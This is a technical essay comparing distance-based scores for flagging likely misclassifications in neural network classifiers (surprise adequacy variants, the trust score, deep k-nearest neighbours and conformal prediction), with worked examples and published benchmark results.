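Suppose the training set in the example gains an input at (1, −0.25), which the network assigns to class 2. The reference point (1, 0) is now only 0.25 from another class. A is still 0.5 from its reference point, but its DSA rises from 0.125 to 2. That may be partly justified, since the new training input is only 0.56 from A. D's rise from 2.5 to 40 is harder to justify, because its d_other falls only from 10.8 to 10.25. The denominator is measured from the reference point, which may be far from the test input. Every test input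 with that reference point gets a higher score, so one odd training input could move a group of test inputs up the labelling order.

The opposite problem arises when a test input lies beside a single odd training input. Suppose the training set gains an input at (1, 9.9), which the network assigns to class 1, instead of the one at (1, −0.25). D's dist_a falls from 10 to 0.1, and its dist_b rises from 4 to 10.7 because the new reference point is far from class 2. D's DSA therefore drops from 2.5, the highest of the five scores, to 0.009, the lowest.

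Weiss and colleagues raise this problem for test inputs close to noise in the training data. Ouyang and colleagues (2021) describe a similar case in *Improved Surprise Adequacy Tools for Corner Case Data Description and Detection*. An unusual test input may happen to have one equally unusual training input beside it. They object that dist_a is then almost zero, so the formula gives the test input a low surprise score.

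The low score seems consistent with defining surprise as difference from the training data, because D now closely resembles a training input. But one training example is weak evidence that the network handles similar inputs well. The network may have memorised that example or learned almost nothing from it. DSA does not distinguish between a test input with one close neighbour and a test input with a thousand, though a tester looking for errors would want it to.

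Using d_other as the denominator would not solve this second problem, because D's ratio would still be about 0.009. Removing stray training inputs before computing DSA might help, but the sampling method that Weiss and colleagues designed to do this did no better than random sampling on MNIST, which contains little noise. Another solution is to compare the test input with several training inputs at once.

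### Three changes to the formula

Ouyang and colleagues tested both remedies, a different denominator and averages over several training inputs. They wanted to find corner cases, which they define as inputs that a network can get wrong after a perturbation no larger than a small limit ε. The definition is meant to include inputs that the network already misclassifies, as well as those close enough to the decision boundary for a tiny change to cause an error. They call the original score DSA0 and compare it with three modified versions:

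- DSA1 replaces dist_b with d_other, so both distances start from the test input. This makes it the inverse of the trust score, the subject of the next section, without that score's filtering step.
- DSA2 replaces the two training inputs with class centres. It divides the distance from the test input to the centre of the predicted class by the distance to the centre of one other class, the one that contains the nearest training input of another class.
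- DSA3 replaces them with local averages. It finds the training input of the predicted class nearest to the test input and averages the members of that class around it. It does the same for the nearest training input of another class, then divides the distances from the test input to the two averages. The tester can define "around" by a fixed radius or by a number of neighbours, such as the 20 that Ouyang and colleagues used on MNIST.

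For inputs A to E in the original example, DSA1 is 0.14, 1, 7, 0.93 and 0.58. C now has the highest score, and D and E fall below B. DSA1 is 1 on the nearest-neighbour boundary and above 1 when the test input is closer to another class than to its own. In this respect it fits the boundary argument much better than the original ratio does.

Using the class centres (0.5, 0) and (5.5, 0), DSA2 gives 0.25, 1, 4, 0.91 and 0.6, which puts the inputs in the same order as DSA1.

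DSA0 and DSA1 differ little for familiar inputs. The limits on d_other imply that, as long as the DSA is below 1,

DSA/(1 + DSA) ≤ DSA1 ≤ DSA/(1 − DSA).

DSA1 must therefore lie between 0.091 and 0.111 when DSA is 0.1, and between 0.33 and 1 when DSA is 0.5. The choice of denominator can make a large difference only for inputs that are already fairly surprising.

Class centres can also misrepresent a class. Some people write a 7 with a bar through the stem and others write it without one. If the two styles form separate clusters in activation space, the class centre may lie between them, far from any real 7. Ouyang and colleagues say that centres fail to capture local features in some cases, such as when the data is imbalanced, so they propose DSA3. They also state that the amount of computation DSA2 needs depends only on the number of classes, whereas the other versions need comparisons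 with the whole training set. This seems to understate the computation, because their definition of DSA2 still requires a search for the nearest training input of another class.

### Results with single neighbours and averages

In their experiments, Ouyang and colleagues counted only misclassified inputs as corner cases. The results therefore show how well each score finds errors, but do not directly test whether it measures closeness to a class boundary.

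They trained a five-layer network on MNIST. It misclassified 83 of the 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 99.17%. They also trained a network to separate defective metal castings from sound ones, using 6,633 training and 715 test photographs from industrial quality inspection. Its accuracy was 97.90%, or about 15 errors. The AUC-ROC values for finding misclassified images were as follows:

| Score | Comparison | MNIST, last layer | Casting defects |
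|---|---|---|---|
| DSA0 | Original formula | 0.976 | 0.799 |
| DSA1 | d_other as the denominator | 0.983 | 0.800 |
| DSA2 | Class centres | 0.988 | Above 0.99 |
| DSA3 | Averages of nearby training inputs | 0.997 | Above 0.99 |

DSA1 differs from DSA0 only in its denominator, so comparing the two isolates the effect of using d_other. The gain was 0.007 on MNIST and almost zero on the castings. Replacing single training inputs with averages had a larger effect, with DSA3 gaining another 0.014 over DSA1 on MNIST and the averages bringing nearly all of the improvement on the castings. On these results, the formula's reliance on single neighbours is a more serious practical weakness than where it measures dist_b from.

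The evidence for this is thin, however, because the networks made so few errors. Each misclassified casting accounts for one fifteenth of the AUC-ROC, so moving three of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top could raise it from 0.80 to 0.99. On MNIST, moving two of the 83 misclassified images could account for the whole gap between DSA0 and DSA3. Ouyang and colleagues report results for one network per dataset, so their results don't show how much the differences would vary if the networks were retrained.

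In their other experiments, they altered the MNIST test images with four adversarial attacks, and DSA3 was the best of the four scores at finding the misclassified images in each altered set. It also found the most errors among the highest-scoring images on CIFAR-10, with a network of six convolutional layers. These results make it less likely that DSA3 did best by luck alone, although the four altered sets are not independent evidence because they all come from the same MNIST images and network.

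A geometrical reason may explain why the denominator mattered so little. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually almost perpendicular. Suppose the direction from the reference point to the test input is perpendicular to the direction from the reference point to its nearest neighbour in another class. If that neighbour is also the nearest one of another class to the test input, Pythagoras's theorem gives

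d_other = √(dist_a² + dist_b²),

and therefore DSA1 = DSA/√(1 + DSA²). This rises whenever DSA rises, so both scores would put the inputs in exactly the same order. D is such a case in the example. Real traces would fit the pattern only approximately, and Ouyang and colleagues did not measure these angles.

This explanation would not apply to a trace with very few values. One of the layers used for the castings was the output layer, which needs only one or two neurons for two classes. Thousands of training traces probably fill much of that small space, so almost any test image will have a close neighbour in its predicted class. The value of dist_a then depends largely on chance gaps between training traces. The distances to the two class centres mainly reflect how strongly the network favours one class over the other, which is also what softmax confidence measures. Part of the gain from averaging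 at that layer may therefore come from making DSA behave more like softmax confidence.

The comparison also omits a version that uses averages but keeps the original type of denominator. This version would divide the distance from the test input to its own class's average by the distance between the two averages. Because DSA2 and DSA3 change the denominator and introduce averages at the same time, it is impossible to tell from their results whether measuring from the test input helps once the formula no longer relies on single neighbours.

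Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that all three changes are additions to the original formula, which limits what they can discover, and suggest exploring other definitions. One candidate they mention, from *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, uses the silhouette coefficient, a standard measure of how much better a point fits its own cluster than the next closest one.

### Whether boundary inputs make good tests

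Even a perfect measure of closeness to the decision boundary would help a tester only if inputs near the boundary made good tests. Many probably do, because a small change in such an input can change the prediction, so a little noise or a slightly different camera angle may be enough to cause an error. A developer can also use these inputs to identify classes the network has difficulty separating, such as the digits 4 and 9, and collect more examples of both.

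However, some boundary inputs are ambiguous. Annotators may disagree about whether a scrawl is a 4 or a 9, and people would not necessarily call a network's wrong answer a mistake. In experiments by Ouyang and colleagues, the highest-scoring MNIST images had unusual shapes, thick strokes or a strong slant, and the researchers thought people might misread them too. The highest-scoring CIFAR-10 images were dark. How much such cases matter depends on the application, since dark images may matter little for sorting holiday pictures, but a car's camera has to work at night.

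A tester who looks for inputs close to the boundary would also miss confident errors, where the network places an input deep inside the region of the wrong class. Softmax confidence is likely to be high for such an input, so a tester who relies on confidence would miss the error too. DSA may catch it if the input is also far from the training inputs of that class. The behaviour that makes DSA a poor measure of closeness for D and E could therefore help testers find errors.

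The claim about diversity has a different problem, because every input in a test set can be close to a boundary without the set being diverse. A test set containing only images on the boundary between 4 and 9 would reveal little about the other eight digits. Surprise coverage, which Kim and colleagues propose, is higher when a set's scores are spread across the whole range, from low to high. That is a sensible way to seek variety, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that an input becomes more valuable as it gets closer to a boundary.

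Their warning that overly surprising inputs may be irrelevant also fits poorly with the boundary argument. They support it with earlier work on software robustness testing, in which more distant inputs were more likely to trigger exceptions but might be less relevant as tests. An input can't be closer to a boundary than on the boundary itself, so a score that measured only closeness would not need an artificial ceiling to keep out irrelevant inputs. The warning makes sense if a high DSA can also come from distance to all the training data, as it does for E.

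Experiments in which high-DSA inputs are often misclassified can't settle which interpretation is right, because we would expect that result under either one. Looking at dist_a and d_other separately is more informative. For C, dist_a is 3.5 and d_other is 0.5, so C is much closer to another class than to its own. For D, they are 10 and 10.8, so D is far from both classes.

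## The trust score: comparing distances from the input itself

The trust score divides d_other by dist_a, so both distances are measured from the test input. Jiang, Kim and colleagues proposed it in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018) to help people decide whether to rely on a prediction. A hospital, for example, could accept diagnoses with high scores and send the rest to a doctor. A higher score means a more trustworthy prediction, so the scale runs opposite to DSA's.

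Suppose a network labels a photograph as a cat, but the nearest training image of a cat is twice as far away as the nearest training image of a dog. The trust score is 0.5. Whenever the score is below 1, a classifier that copied the label of the nearest training input would have chosen a different class. Jiang and colleagues treat that disagreement as a warning.

### Filtering the training data

Before measuring any distances, Jiang and colleagues remove isolated training inputs. The complete method has five steps:

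1. Sort the training inputs by their true labels.
2. For each training input, find the smallest radius that takes in *k* training inputs of the same class, counting the input itself.
3. Discard the fraction α of each class with the largest radii.
4. Measure the distances from the test input to the nearest remaining training input of the predicted class and to the nearest remaining one of any other class.
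5. Divide the distance to the other class by the distance to the predicted class.

In symbols, let *H*_c be the training inputs of class *c* that survive the filter, *h*(*x*) the predicted class, and *d*(*x*, *H*) the distance from *x* to the nearest member of *H*. The trust score is

*t*(*x*) = min *d*(*x*, *H*_c) / *d*(*x*, *H*_h(x)), where the minimum is over all classes *c* ≠ *h*(*x*).

A large radius means an input has few close neighbours in its own class. Jiang and colleagues used *k* = 10 throughout. They chose α by cross-validation, which tries several values on held-out parts of the training data and keeps the one that works best. They report that results were not very sensitive to either setting.

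The filter can discard the stray training inputs that distort DSA. In the earlier example, adding a class 1 training input at (1, 9.9) cut the DSA of D from 2.5 to 0.009. Without a filter, the same stray would raise D's trust score from 1.08 to about 108. If *k* is 2 and α is one third, the stray has a radius of 9.9, because its nearest neighbour in class 1 is at (1, 0). The other two members of the class have a radius of 1, so the filter discards the stray and D's trust score returns to 1.08.

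Since the radii are based only on neighbours with the same label, the filter can remove a mislabelled input in the middle of another class. However, it discards the same fraction of a clean class as of a noisy one. If only a few of the training 7s have a bar through the stem, it may remove them even though they are valid 7s. It can also miss clustered errors, because ten nearly identical odd inputs would all have small radii when *k* is 10.

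The filter also takes time. On the 60,000 MNIST training images, it makes about 360 million comparisons, matching every image against every other in its class, but it runs only once. Jiang and colleagues skipped the filter on their larger datasets.

### True labels and the choice of space

DSA groups the training inputs by the class that the network predicts for them, whereas the trust score groups them by their true labels. The choice affects scores near training inputs that the network misclassifies. Suppose again that the training set has an extra input at (2, 0), which belongs to class 2 but which the network assigns to class 1. If the inputs are grouped by true label, test input B at (3, 0) is at distance 1 from class 2 and distance 2 from its predicted class, so its trust score is 0.5. Grouping by prediction gives a score of 2.

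Because the trust score uses true labels, a training input that the model misclassifies lowers the trust in similar test inputs, whereas in DSA the same mistake lowers their surprise. True labels therefore seem better for finding wrong predictions, and a tester who has the training data will usually have the labels too.

The trust score also works in any space where distances are meaningful, whether that space holds raw inputs, the activations of a chosen layer, or vectors from a separate model. It therefore applies to classifiers without neurons, such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. A similar ratio appears in conformal prediction, a statistical method that the next section introduces.

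### How far DSA determines the trust score

Suppose a tester skips the filter, computes both the trust score and DSA from activation traces, and groups the training inputs the same way for both. The trust score *t* is then d_other/dist_a. Its reciprocal is DSA1, the variant that *Corner Case Data Description and Detection* (Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues, 2021) proposed for finding inputs that a network gets wrong.

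The triangle inequality limits d_other to values between dist_b − dist_a and dist_b + dist_a. Dividing by dist_a gives

1/DSA − 1 ≤ *t* ≤ 1/DSA + 1.

The trust score can't be negative either, so the lower limit becomes 0 when the DSA is above 1. These limits put the five test inputs in the following ranges.

| Test input | DSA | Lowest possible *t* | Actual *t* | Highest possible *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
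| A | 0.125 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0.875 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 2.14 |
| D | 2.5 | 0 | 1.08 | 1.4 |
| E | 1.4 | 0 | 1.71 | 1.71 |

As with DSA1, the choice of denominator matters little for familiar inputs, where the trust score is close to the reciprocal of DSA. An input with a DSA of 0.05, for example, must have a trust score between 19 and 21.

The limits also guarantee that the two scores agree about which of two inputs is more doubtful if the reciprocals of the inputs' DSA values differ by more than 2. For example, the scores must agree for DSA values of 0.05 and 0.06, whose reciprocals are 20 and about 16.7. If both inputs have a DSA of 0.5 or more, the reciprocals lie between 0 and 2, so they can't differ by more than 2. The scores may still agree on such inputs, but the limits don't guarantee it.

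C and D show how much the trust score and DSA can disagree. C has the lowest trust score of the five inputs but only the third-highest DSA. D has the highest DSA, but its trust score of 1.08 is higher than those of B and C. A tester who could label only one input would pick C using the trust score and D using DSA.

DSA and the trust score differ more as an input moves away from all the training data. Moving D from (1, 10) to (1, 100) raises its DSA from 2.5 to 25 and lowers its trust score from 1.08 to 1.0008. The trust score approaches 1 because d_other and dist_a both grow while the difference between them stays bounded. If the training inputs are divided into the predicted class and all other classes, that difference can be no larger than the greatest distance from any training input to its nearest neighbour in the other group, which is fixed.

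A trust score near 1 can therefore come from a borderline input or a remote one. The score can still help flag remote inputs, because most ordinary inputs may score well above 1. The traffic sign given to an animal classifier could still rank among the more suspicious inputs. But it would rank below every input that is clearly closer to another class than to its predicted class, and moving it even farther from the training data would not make it rank as more suspicious.

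### The theorem about the best possible classifier

Jiang and colleagues also proved a theorem about what high and low trust scores mean. It compares the classifier in use with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class for a given input. This means no classifier with the same information can make fewer errors on average than the Bayes-optimal one.

The theorem rests on two main assumptions. The first is that the data of each class lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, apart from a fraction of noise smaller than α. The second is that class *i* is more probable than class *j* for any input whose distance to the dense region of *i* is less than (1 − γ) times its distance to the dense region of *j*, where the margin γ depends on the data.

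Under these assumptions, and with enough training data, a sufficiently low trust score implies that the classifier disagrees with the Bayes-optimal one, and a sufficiently high score implies that it agrees. This holds with high probability for all inputs and all classifiers at once. For example, if γ is 0.2 and the training data are unlimited, a score below 0.8 implies disagreement and a score above 1.25 implies agreement, but the theorem guarantees nothing for scores in between. With limited data, the thresholds are stricter.

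With unlimited data, the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption about distance. If the score is below 0.8, some other class is closer than the predicted one by more than the margin, so that other class is more probable and the best classifier would not have predicted the same class. If the score is above 1.25, the predicted class is closer than every other class by more than the margin, so the predicted class is the most probable.

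The harder part of the proof shows that the filter can recover the dense regions from a finite sample. The bound on its error depends on the dimension *d* of the surface, and the number of pixels or neurons does not affect how fast it shrinks, which is encouraging for traces with thousands of entries. The bound can still shrink slowly because it includes a term proportional to *n*^(−1/(2*d*)), where *n* is the number of training inputs. Halving this term takes 16 times as much data when *d* is 2 and about a million times as much when *d* is 10.

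A classifier can also agree with the best possible classifier and still be wrong. Suppose a certain scrawl is a 4 in 60% of cases and a 9 in the other 40%. The best classifier labels it a 4 and is wrong 40% of the time. Jiang and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't guarantee that the score can predict misclassification. They claim only that the score can show when a classifier "is making an unreasonable decision".

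The best possible classifier is also limited by the information it receives. If a user computes distances between activation traces, the theorem refers to the best classifier that sees only the traces. For a 4 with a closed top, a network might produce a trace deep among those of the training 9s. The best guess from the trace alone would be 9. The network's prediction of 9 would get a high trust score and agree with the best classifier, but it would be wrong.

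The theorem does not apply to DSA because, as E showed, a high DSA doesn't indicate which class the test input is closer to. Therefore, no threshold on DSA is enough to prove that the network disagrees with the best classifier.

The guarantee of agreement comes closer to applying to DSA, because a low DSA implies a high trust score. With γ = 0.2 and unlimited data, a DSA below 0.44 would imply a trust score above 1.25. But this would apply only to a version of DSA that used the filter and true labels. DSA groups inputs by predicted class, so a class can include inputs the network misclassified, and its region may differ from the one in the theorem.

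### The original experiments

Jiang and colleagues began with five small datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of common benchmarks. On each dataset they trained a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression, which is in effect a neural network without hidden layers. They ranked the test inputs by trust score and checked the classifier's error rate at both ends of the ranking. If the score is good, the classifier makes many errors on the least trusted inputs and few on the most trusted.

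On average over repeated random splits of the data, the trust score did better than the classifier's own confidence across these datasets and classifiers. Part of the advantage may come from tuning, since Jiang and colleagues chose α by how well the trust score found errors within the training data, while the confidence score had no setting to adjust.

They also compared the trust score with a ratio that ignores the classifier's prediction and divides the distance to the nearest class by the distance to the second nearest. A is 0.5 from class 1 and 3.5 from class 2, and C is the reverse, so both get a ratio of 0.14, even though the network's prediction of class 1 fits A much better than C. The trust score also outperformed this ratio, so using the prediction appears to help, although the filter may have contributed to the improvement.

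As Jiang and colleagues trained a network longer on a small dataset of digits, the network improved and the trust score's advantage over confidence shrank. They concluded that the trust score adds less to a better model.

Jiang and colleagues then tested the trust score on four image datasets, with a convolutional network for each. The networks' test accuracies were 99.07% on MNIST, 95.45% on SVHN, 93.56% on CIFAR-10 and 70.48% on CIFAR-100. They computed distances in the layer of raw class scores, in the layer before it, and in a version of that earlier layer compressed to 20 dimensions. They used no filter, so apart from the use of true labels, this was the version of the trust score that the DSA limits describe.

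On these images, the trust score offered little or no improvement over confidence, and Jiang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 result essentially negative. The CIFAR-100 network was the least accurate of the four, so high accuracy can't explain that result. The number of classes may have contributed. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so the trust score searches 500 images for the nearest one in the predicted class and 49,500 for the nearest one in any other class. One of those 49,500 may well lie close to the test image by chance.

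Jiang and colleagues state in their abstract that the trust score consistently outperforms confidence, but in their conclusion they limit this claim to data of low to medium dimension. The narrower claim fits their experiments better.

### Independent comparisons on image data

Between 2019 and 2022, other researchers compared the trust score with softmax confidence, mostly on networks that are small by current standards. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) used the original trust score code and followed Jiang and colleagues' network designs for the four image datasets. The paper also added a simpler MNIST network with one hidden layer and a network that labels every pixel of the road scenes in the CamVid dataset.

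They reported AUC-ROC for separating errors from correct predictions, but relied mainly on average precision. Average precision is the share of flagged inputs that are real errors, averaged over all levels of recall (the share of all errors that are flagged).

| Dataset and network | AUC-ROC, confidence | AUC-ROC, trust score | Average precision, confidence | Average precision, trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
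| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.377 | 0.522 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.351 | 0.359 |
| SVHN | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.482 | 0.433 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.915 | 0.885 | 0.454 | 0.381 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.842 | 0.720 | 0.668 |
| CamVid | 0.844 | 0.683 | 0.485 | 0.204 |

The trust score had the higher AUC-ROC only for the simple MNIST network, where its gain was tiny by AUC-ROC but large by average precision. When errors are rare, moving a few dozen correct predictions out of the most suspicious group barely changes AUC-ROC, but it saves a tester from checking them. On SVHN and both CIFAR datasets, the trust score was worse by both measures.

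The CamVid result is less informative. Every training pixel is a possible neighbour, so searching all of them required too much computation, and Corbière and colleagues kept only a small random sample. The poor result may be due as much to the missing neighbours as to the score itself.

Corbière and colleagues also proposed a rival, an extra network that learns to predict the probability the classifier gives to the true class. It beat both scores on all six tests, although its AUC-ROC was always less than 0.01 above that of confidence. They had an interest in showing the trust score's weaknesses, but their results on the larger image datasets agree with Jiang and colleagues' own findings.

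They suggest that the trust score works less well because distances become less meaningful in spaces with many dimensions. This does happen with random data. Two random points in a 500-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 are about 9.1 apart on average, with a standard deviation of only about 0.24. A point's nearest and farthest neighbours are then almost equally far away, so every trust score would be close to 1.

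Activation traces are far from random, though, and the original experiments don't fit this explanation well. Jiang and colleagues saw little difference between the layers they tried, even though the compressed layer had 20 dimensions and the raw class scores on CIFAR-10 had only ten. If the number of dimensions were the main problem, the trust score should have done clearly better in the smaller spaces.

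How well the network separates the classes may matter more. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence scores on six medical image datasets. They trained most of the networks five times each and repeated part of the comparison with two other network designs. No score consistently beat softmax confidence. The trust score did well on four of the datasets, but it was significantly worse than confidence on images of kidney cells and on chest X-rays with signs of pneumonia.

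Bernhardt and colleagues then drew two-dimensional maps of the training activations and saw that the classes overlapped more on the two datasets where the trust score failed. The theorem would lead us to expect this, since it assumes that the closer class is also the more probable one. The evidence is only suggestive, because such maps can distort distances and there were just two failures.

The network classified only 66% of the kidney images correctly, which left plenty of room for another score to help, but the trust score did worse than confidence. More training on one task may reduce the trust score's advantage, as the earlier result suggests, but low accuracy on a different task doesn't mean that it will have one.

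### Tables of data and combined scores

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, tested the trust score on images and on tabular data, the kind on which Jiang and colleagues had reported consistent gains. The three datasets in the main comparison concern letter recognition, satellite measurements and credit card defaults. The AUC-ROC values for identifying wrong predictions, averaged over five runs, were as follows.

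| Classifier | Letters, confidence | Letters, trust score | Satellite, confidence | Satellite, trust score | Credit cards, confidence | Credit cards, trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.853 | 0.958 | 0.881 | 0.916 | 0.652 | 0.616 |
| Random forest | 0.939 | 0.910 | 0.903 | 0.885 | 0.689 | 0.597 |
| Neural network | 0.907 | 0.885 | 0.844 | 0.881 | 0.690 | 0.602 |

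The trust score won three of the nine comparisons, two of them with logistic regression. This is probably because logistic regression can draw only straight boundaries between classes, so nearby training inputs reveal mistakes that it could not avoid. The trust score lost every comparison that used a random forest, which can already follow local patterns in the data.

The trust score did worse with all three classifiers on the credit card default data. Customers with very similar records may well differ in whether they pay, in which case the nearest customer's label is weak evidence of whether another customer will default. These results count against a general claim that the trust score is better on low-dimensional data.

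Its image results were better than those in the earlier study. Replacing confidence with the trust score raised the AUC-ROC from 0.905 to 0.964 on MNIST and from 0.837 to 0.870 on CIFAR-10, but the two scores tied on a set of clothing images. The networks were probably weaker than those of Corbière and colleagues, since confidence had reached 0.915 on CIFAR-10 in their experiments. If so, the two studies are compatible, and the trust score helps most where confidence works badly.

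Xiong and colleagues' own method finds several neighbours in every class, turns their distances into similarities, and trains a small network to weigh these against the classifier's probabilities. For logistic regression, its AUC-ROC was 0.991 on letters and 0.676 on credit cards, higher than either simple score on both datasets. On the satellite data, it learned to give the classifier's probability more weight for the classes where it gave the neighbours less. The method needs labelled validation data for training, but its results suggest that distances to training inputs contain some information that softmax confidence lacks.

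Recent studies seem to test related scores instead of the trust score itself. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tests a simpler score, the distance from an input to the centre of its predicted class, on a ten-class image classifier. Misclassified images were farther from the centre on average, but the AUC-ROC for finding them was 0.822, compared with 0.923 for softmax confidence. Adding the distance to a combination of two confidence measures lowered the AUC-ROC to 0.881. This was a single run, and the score ignores the other classes, so the experiment doesn't show how well the trust score would have done. Adding a distance to confidence can make the ranking worse, as it did here, but Xiong and colleagues' method may avoid this by learning the weights from data.

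Using a second network to turn images into vectors may also help. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) tests a new score that does this for models that match images with text. With one choice of second network, the AUC-ROC for finding errors was 0.887 on photographs of flowers, compared with 0.859 for softmax confidence, and 0.752 on aircraft, compared with 0.726. There was no gain on pets, where softmax confidence already reached 0.899.

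## Deep k-nearest neighbours: counting the labels of neighbours layer by layer

DSA and the trust score each depend on two distances in a single space. Deep k-nearest neighbours instead finds many similar training inputs in several layers of the network and uses only their labels. Papernot and McDaniel (2018) proposed it in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* to check whether the training data support a prediction at every stage. They reason that a misclassified image starts out in its correct class and ends up in the wrong one, so some layer must have moved it towards images of the wrong class. Comparing its neighbours' labels layer by layer may reveal this change.

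### From neighbours to a count

The method has five steps:

1. Record the output of every layer for each training input, along with the input's true label.
2. Run the network on the test input and record the output of every layer.
3. In each layer, find the *k* training inputs whose outputs are most similar to that of the test input.
4. For each candidate label, count the neighbours that have a different label, and add the counts over all layers.
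5. Compare this total with the totals for a set of labelled inputs held out from training, called the calibration set.

The total in step 4 is the nonconformity of the test input with that label, meaning how badly the pair fits the training data. If Ω_λ(*x*) is the list of labels of the *k* neighbours in layer λ, the nonconformity of input *x* with label *j* is

*N*(*x*, *j*) = Σ_λ |{*i* ∈ Ω_λ(*x*) : *i* ≠ *j*}|.

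With 75 neighbours in each of four layers, for example, the number of neighbours whose labels differ from the candidate label can range from 0 to 300.

Papernot and McDaniel measure similarity by the angle between two vectors, not by Euclidean distance. They also use an approximate search, because the first layers can have tens of thousands of activations. The search groups similar vectors in advance and examines only the groups likely to contain near neighbours. A missed neighbour probably matters less here than in DSA, because it affects one label out of 75 rather than the reference point on which the whole score depends.

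### Calibration, confidence and credibility

A raw count is hard to interpret. Whether 30 disagreeing neighbours out of 300 is a lot depends on the dataset and the network, so the last step compares the count with those of ordinary inputs whose labels are known. For each candidate label, the method computes the share of calibration inputs whose nonconformity with their own true label is at least as high as that of the test input:

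*p*_j(*x*) = (number of calibration inputs *c* with *N*(*c*, *y*_c) ≥ *N*(*x*, *j*)) / (number of calibration inputs),

where *y*_c is the true label of *c*. This share is the label's *p*-value, and three results follow from it:

- The prediction is the label with the highest *p*-value.
- The confidence is 1 minus the second-highest *p*-value. It is high if no other label fits well.
- The credibility is the *p*-value of the prediction. It is high if the predicted label itself fits well.

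Suppose an animal classifier has two layers and *k* is 5, so each photograph has ten neighbours. If a photograph's neighbours are seven cats, two dogs and one horse, its nonconformity is 3 with the label cat, 8 with dog and 9 with horse. Suppose also that ten calibration photographs have nonconformities of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 with their true labels. Three of these are at least 3, one is at least 8 and none is at least 9, so the *p*-values are 0.3 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0 for horse. The prediction is cat, with a confidence of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.3.

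The high confidence means dog and horse are poor alternatives. The low credibility means the photograph isn't typical of cats either, since 70% of the calibration photographs fit their labels better. Softmax probabilities can't separate these two judgements because they must add up to 1.

Deep k-nearest neighbours in effect predicts the most common label among the neighbours in all layers, which can differ from the network's own prediction. When it does, credibility describes the wrong label for a tester examining the network. The tester needs the *p*-value of the class the network predicted, which the method computes anyway.

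### The guarantee from conformal prediction

The calibration step comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any measure of nonconformity into predictions with a known error rate. The original form, explained in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007), compares a new example with all earlier ones and repeats the calculation for each candidate label. With a neural network, that would mean retraining for every test input. Papernot and McDaniel therefore use a later variant, in which they train the network once and keep a separate calibration set.

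A conformal predictor can output every label whose *p*-value exceeds a chosen level, rather than a single label. At a level of 5%, this set includes the true label at least 95% of the time, provided that the calibration and test inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have appeared is equally likely. Shuffling a pile of photographs and setting some aside for calibration meets this condition.

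The proof follows almost directly from this definition. If the inputs are exchangeable, the test input's nonconformity with its true label is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all the scores. It therefore has at most a 5% chance of falling among the highest 5%, and the predictor leaves out the true label only when that happens. Strictly, the test input must be included in its own comparison group, as in Shafer and Vovk's formula. Papernot and McDaniel omit it, which raises the limit only from 5% to 5.06% with 750 calibration inputs.

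The same argument limits false alarms. Credibility is the highest *p*-value of any label, so it can't be lower than the true label's *p*-value. A tester who flags every input with a credibility of 5% or less will therefore flag at most about 5% of ordinary inputs by mistake, whatever the network or dataset.

Out-of-distribution inputs have no corresponding guarantee. A traffic sign given to an animal classifier is not exchangeable with the calibration photographs, and none of the available labels is correct. The prediction's credibility will be low only if the nonconformity measure happens to give such inputs high values.

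Shafer and Vovk demonstrate the effect of a milder violation with 9,298 images of handwritten digits. The last 2,007 images, which researchers usually treat as the test set, differ systematically from the first 7,291. When they shuffled all the images, a 95% conformal predictor was wrong about 5% of the time, as intended. In the original order, its error rate was 5% on the first 7,291 images but 8% on the last 2,007.

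The change did affect credibility. In the original order, 7% of the last 2,007 images had a credibility of 5% or less, compared with 4% after shuffling. A tester could have noticed that the group was unusual, but most of its images would have passed the check individually.

### An older nearest-neighbour ratio

The guarantee holds for any measure of nonconformity, but a poor one produces large, uninformative sets of labels. One of the measures in Shafer and Vovk's tutorial is a ratio of two distances:

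*R*(*x*, *y*) = (distance from *x* to the nearest example with label *y*) / (distance from *x* to the nearest example with any other label).

*Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the field, gives the reasoning behind this measure, which is that an example fits badly if it is close to examples with other labels and far from those with its own. *libconform v0.1.0* (2019), which describes a software library for conformal prediction, traces the measure to a 2005 book by Vovk and others. The idea of comparing these two distances therefore predates both DSA and the trust score by at least 13 years.

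When *y* is the predicted class, *R* is the same ratio as DSA1, the reciprocal of the unfiltered trust score. DSA instead divides dist_a by dist_b, which is measured from the reference point. As *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) points out, *R* works in any space with a distance, so it can also be calculated from activation traces.

Conformal prediction calculates *R* for every candidate label, whereas DSA calculates it only for the predicted class. Input C in the earlier example is 3.5 from class 1 and 0.5 from class 2. Its ratio is 7 for class 1, which the network predicts, and 0.14 for class 2. With only two classes, the second ratio adds no information because it is the reciprocal of the first. With ten classes, calculating all the ratios can show which other labels are plausible.

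Calibrating this ratio can show that even a very low value is unusual, if most ordinary examples have a lower one. Shafer and Vovk give an example with 25 iris flowers of two species, *setosa* and *versicolor*. They know the species of 24 and predict that of the last from its sepal length, 6.8. The nearest *versicolor* measures 6.7 and the nearest *setosa* 5.5, so the ratio for *versicolor* is 0.1/1.3, or 0.077. Despite this low ratio, the prediction has a credibility of only 32%, because 17 of the other flowers have a ratio of 0. Each of those 17 has exactly the same sepal length as another flower of its species.

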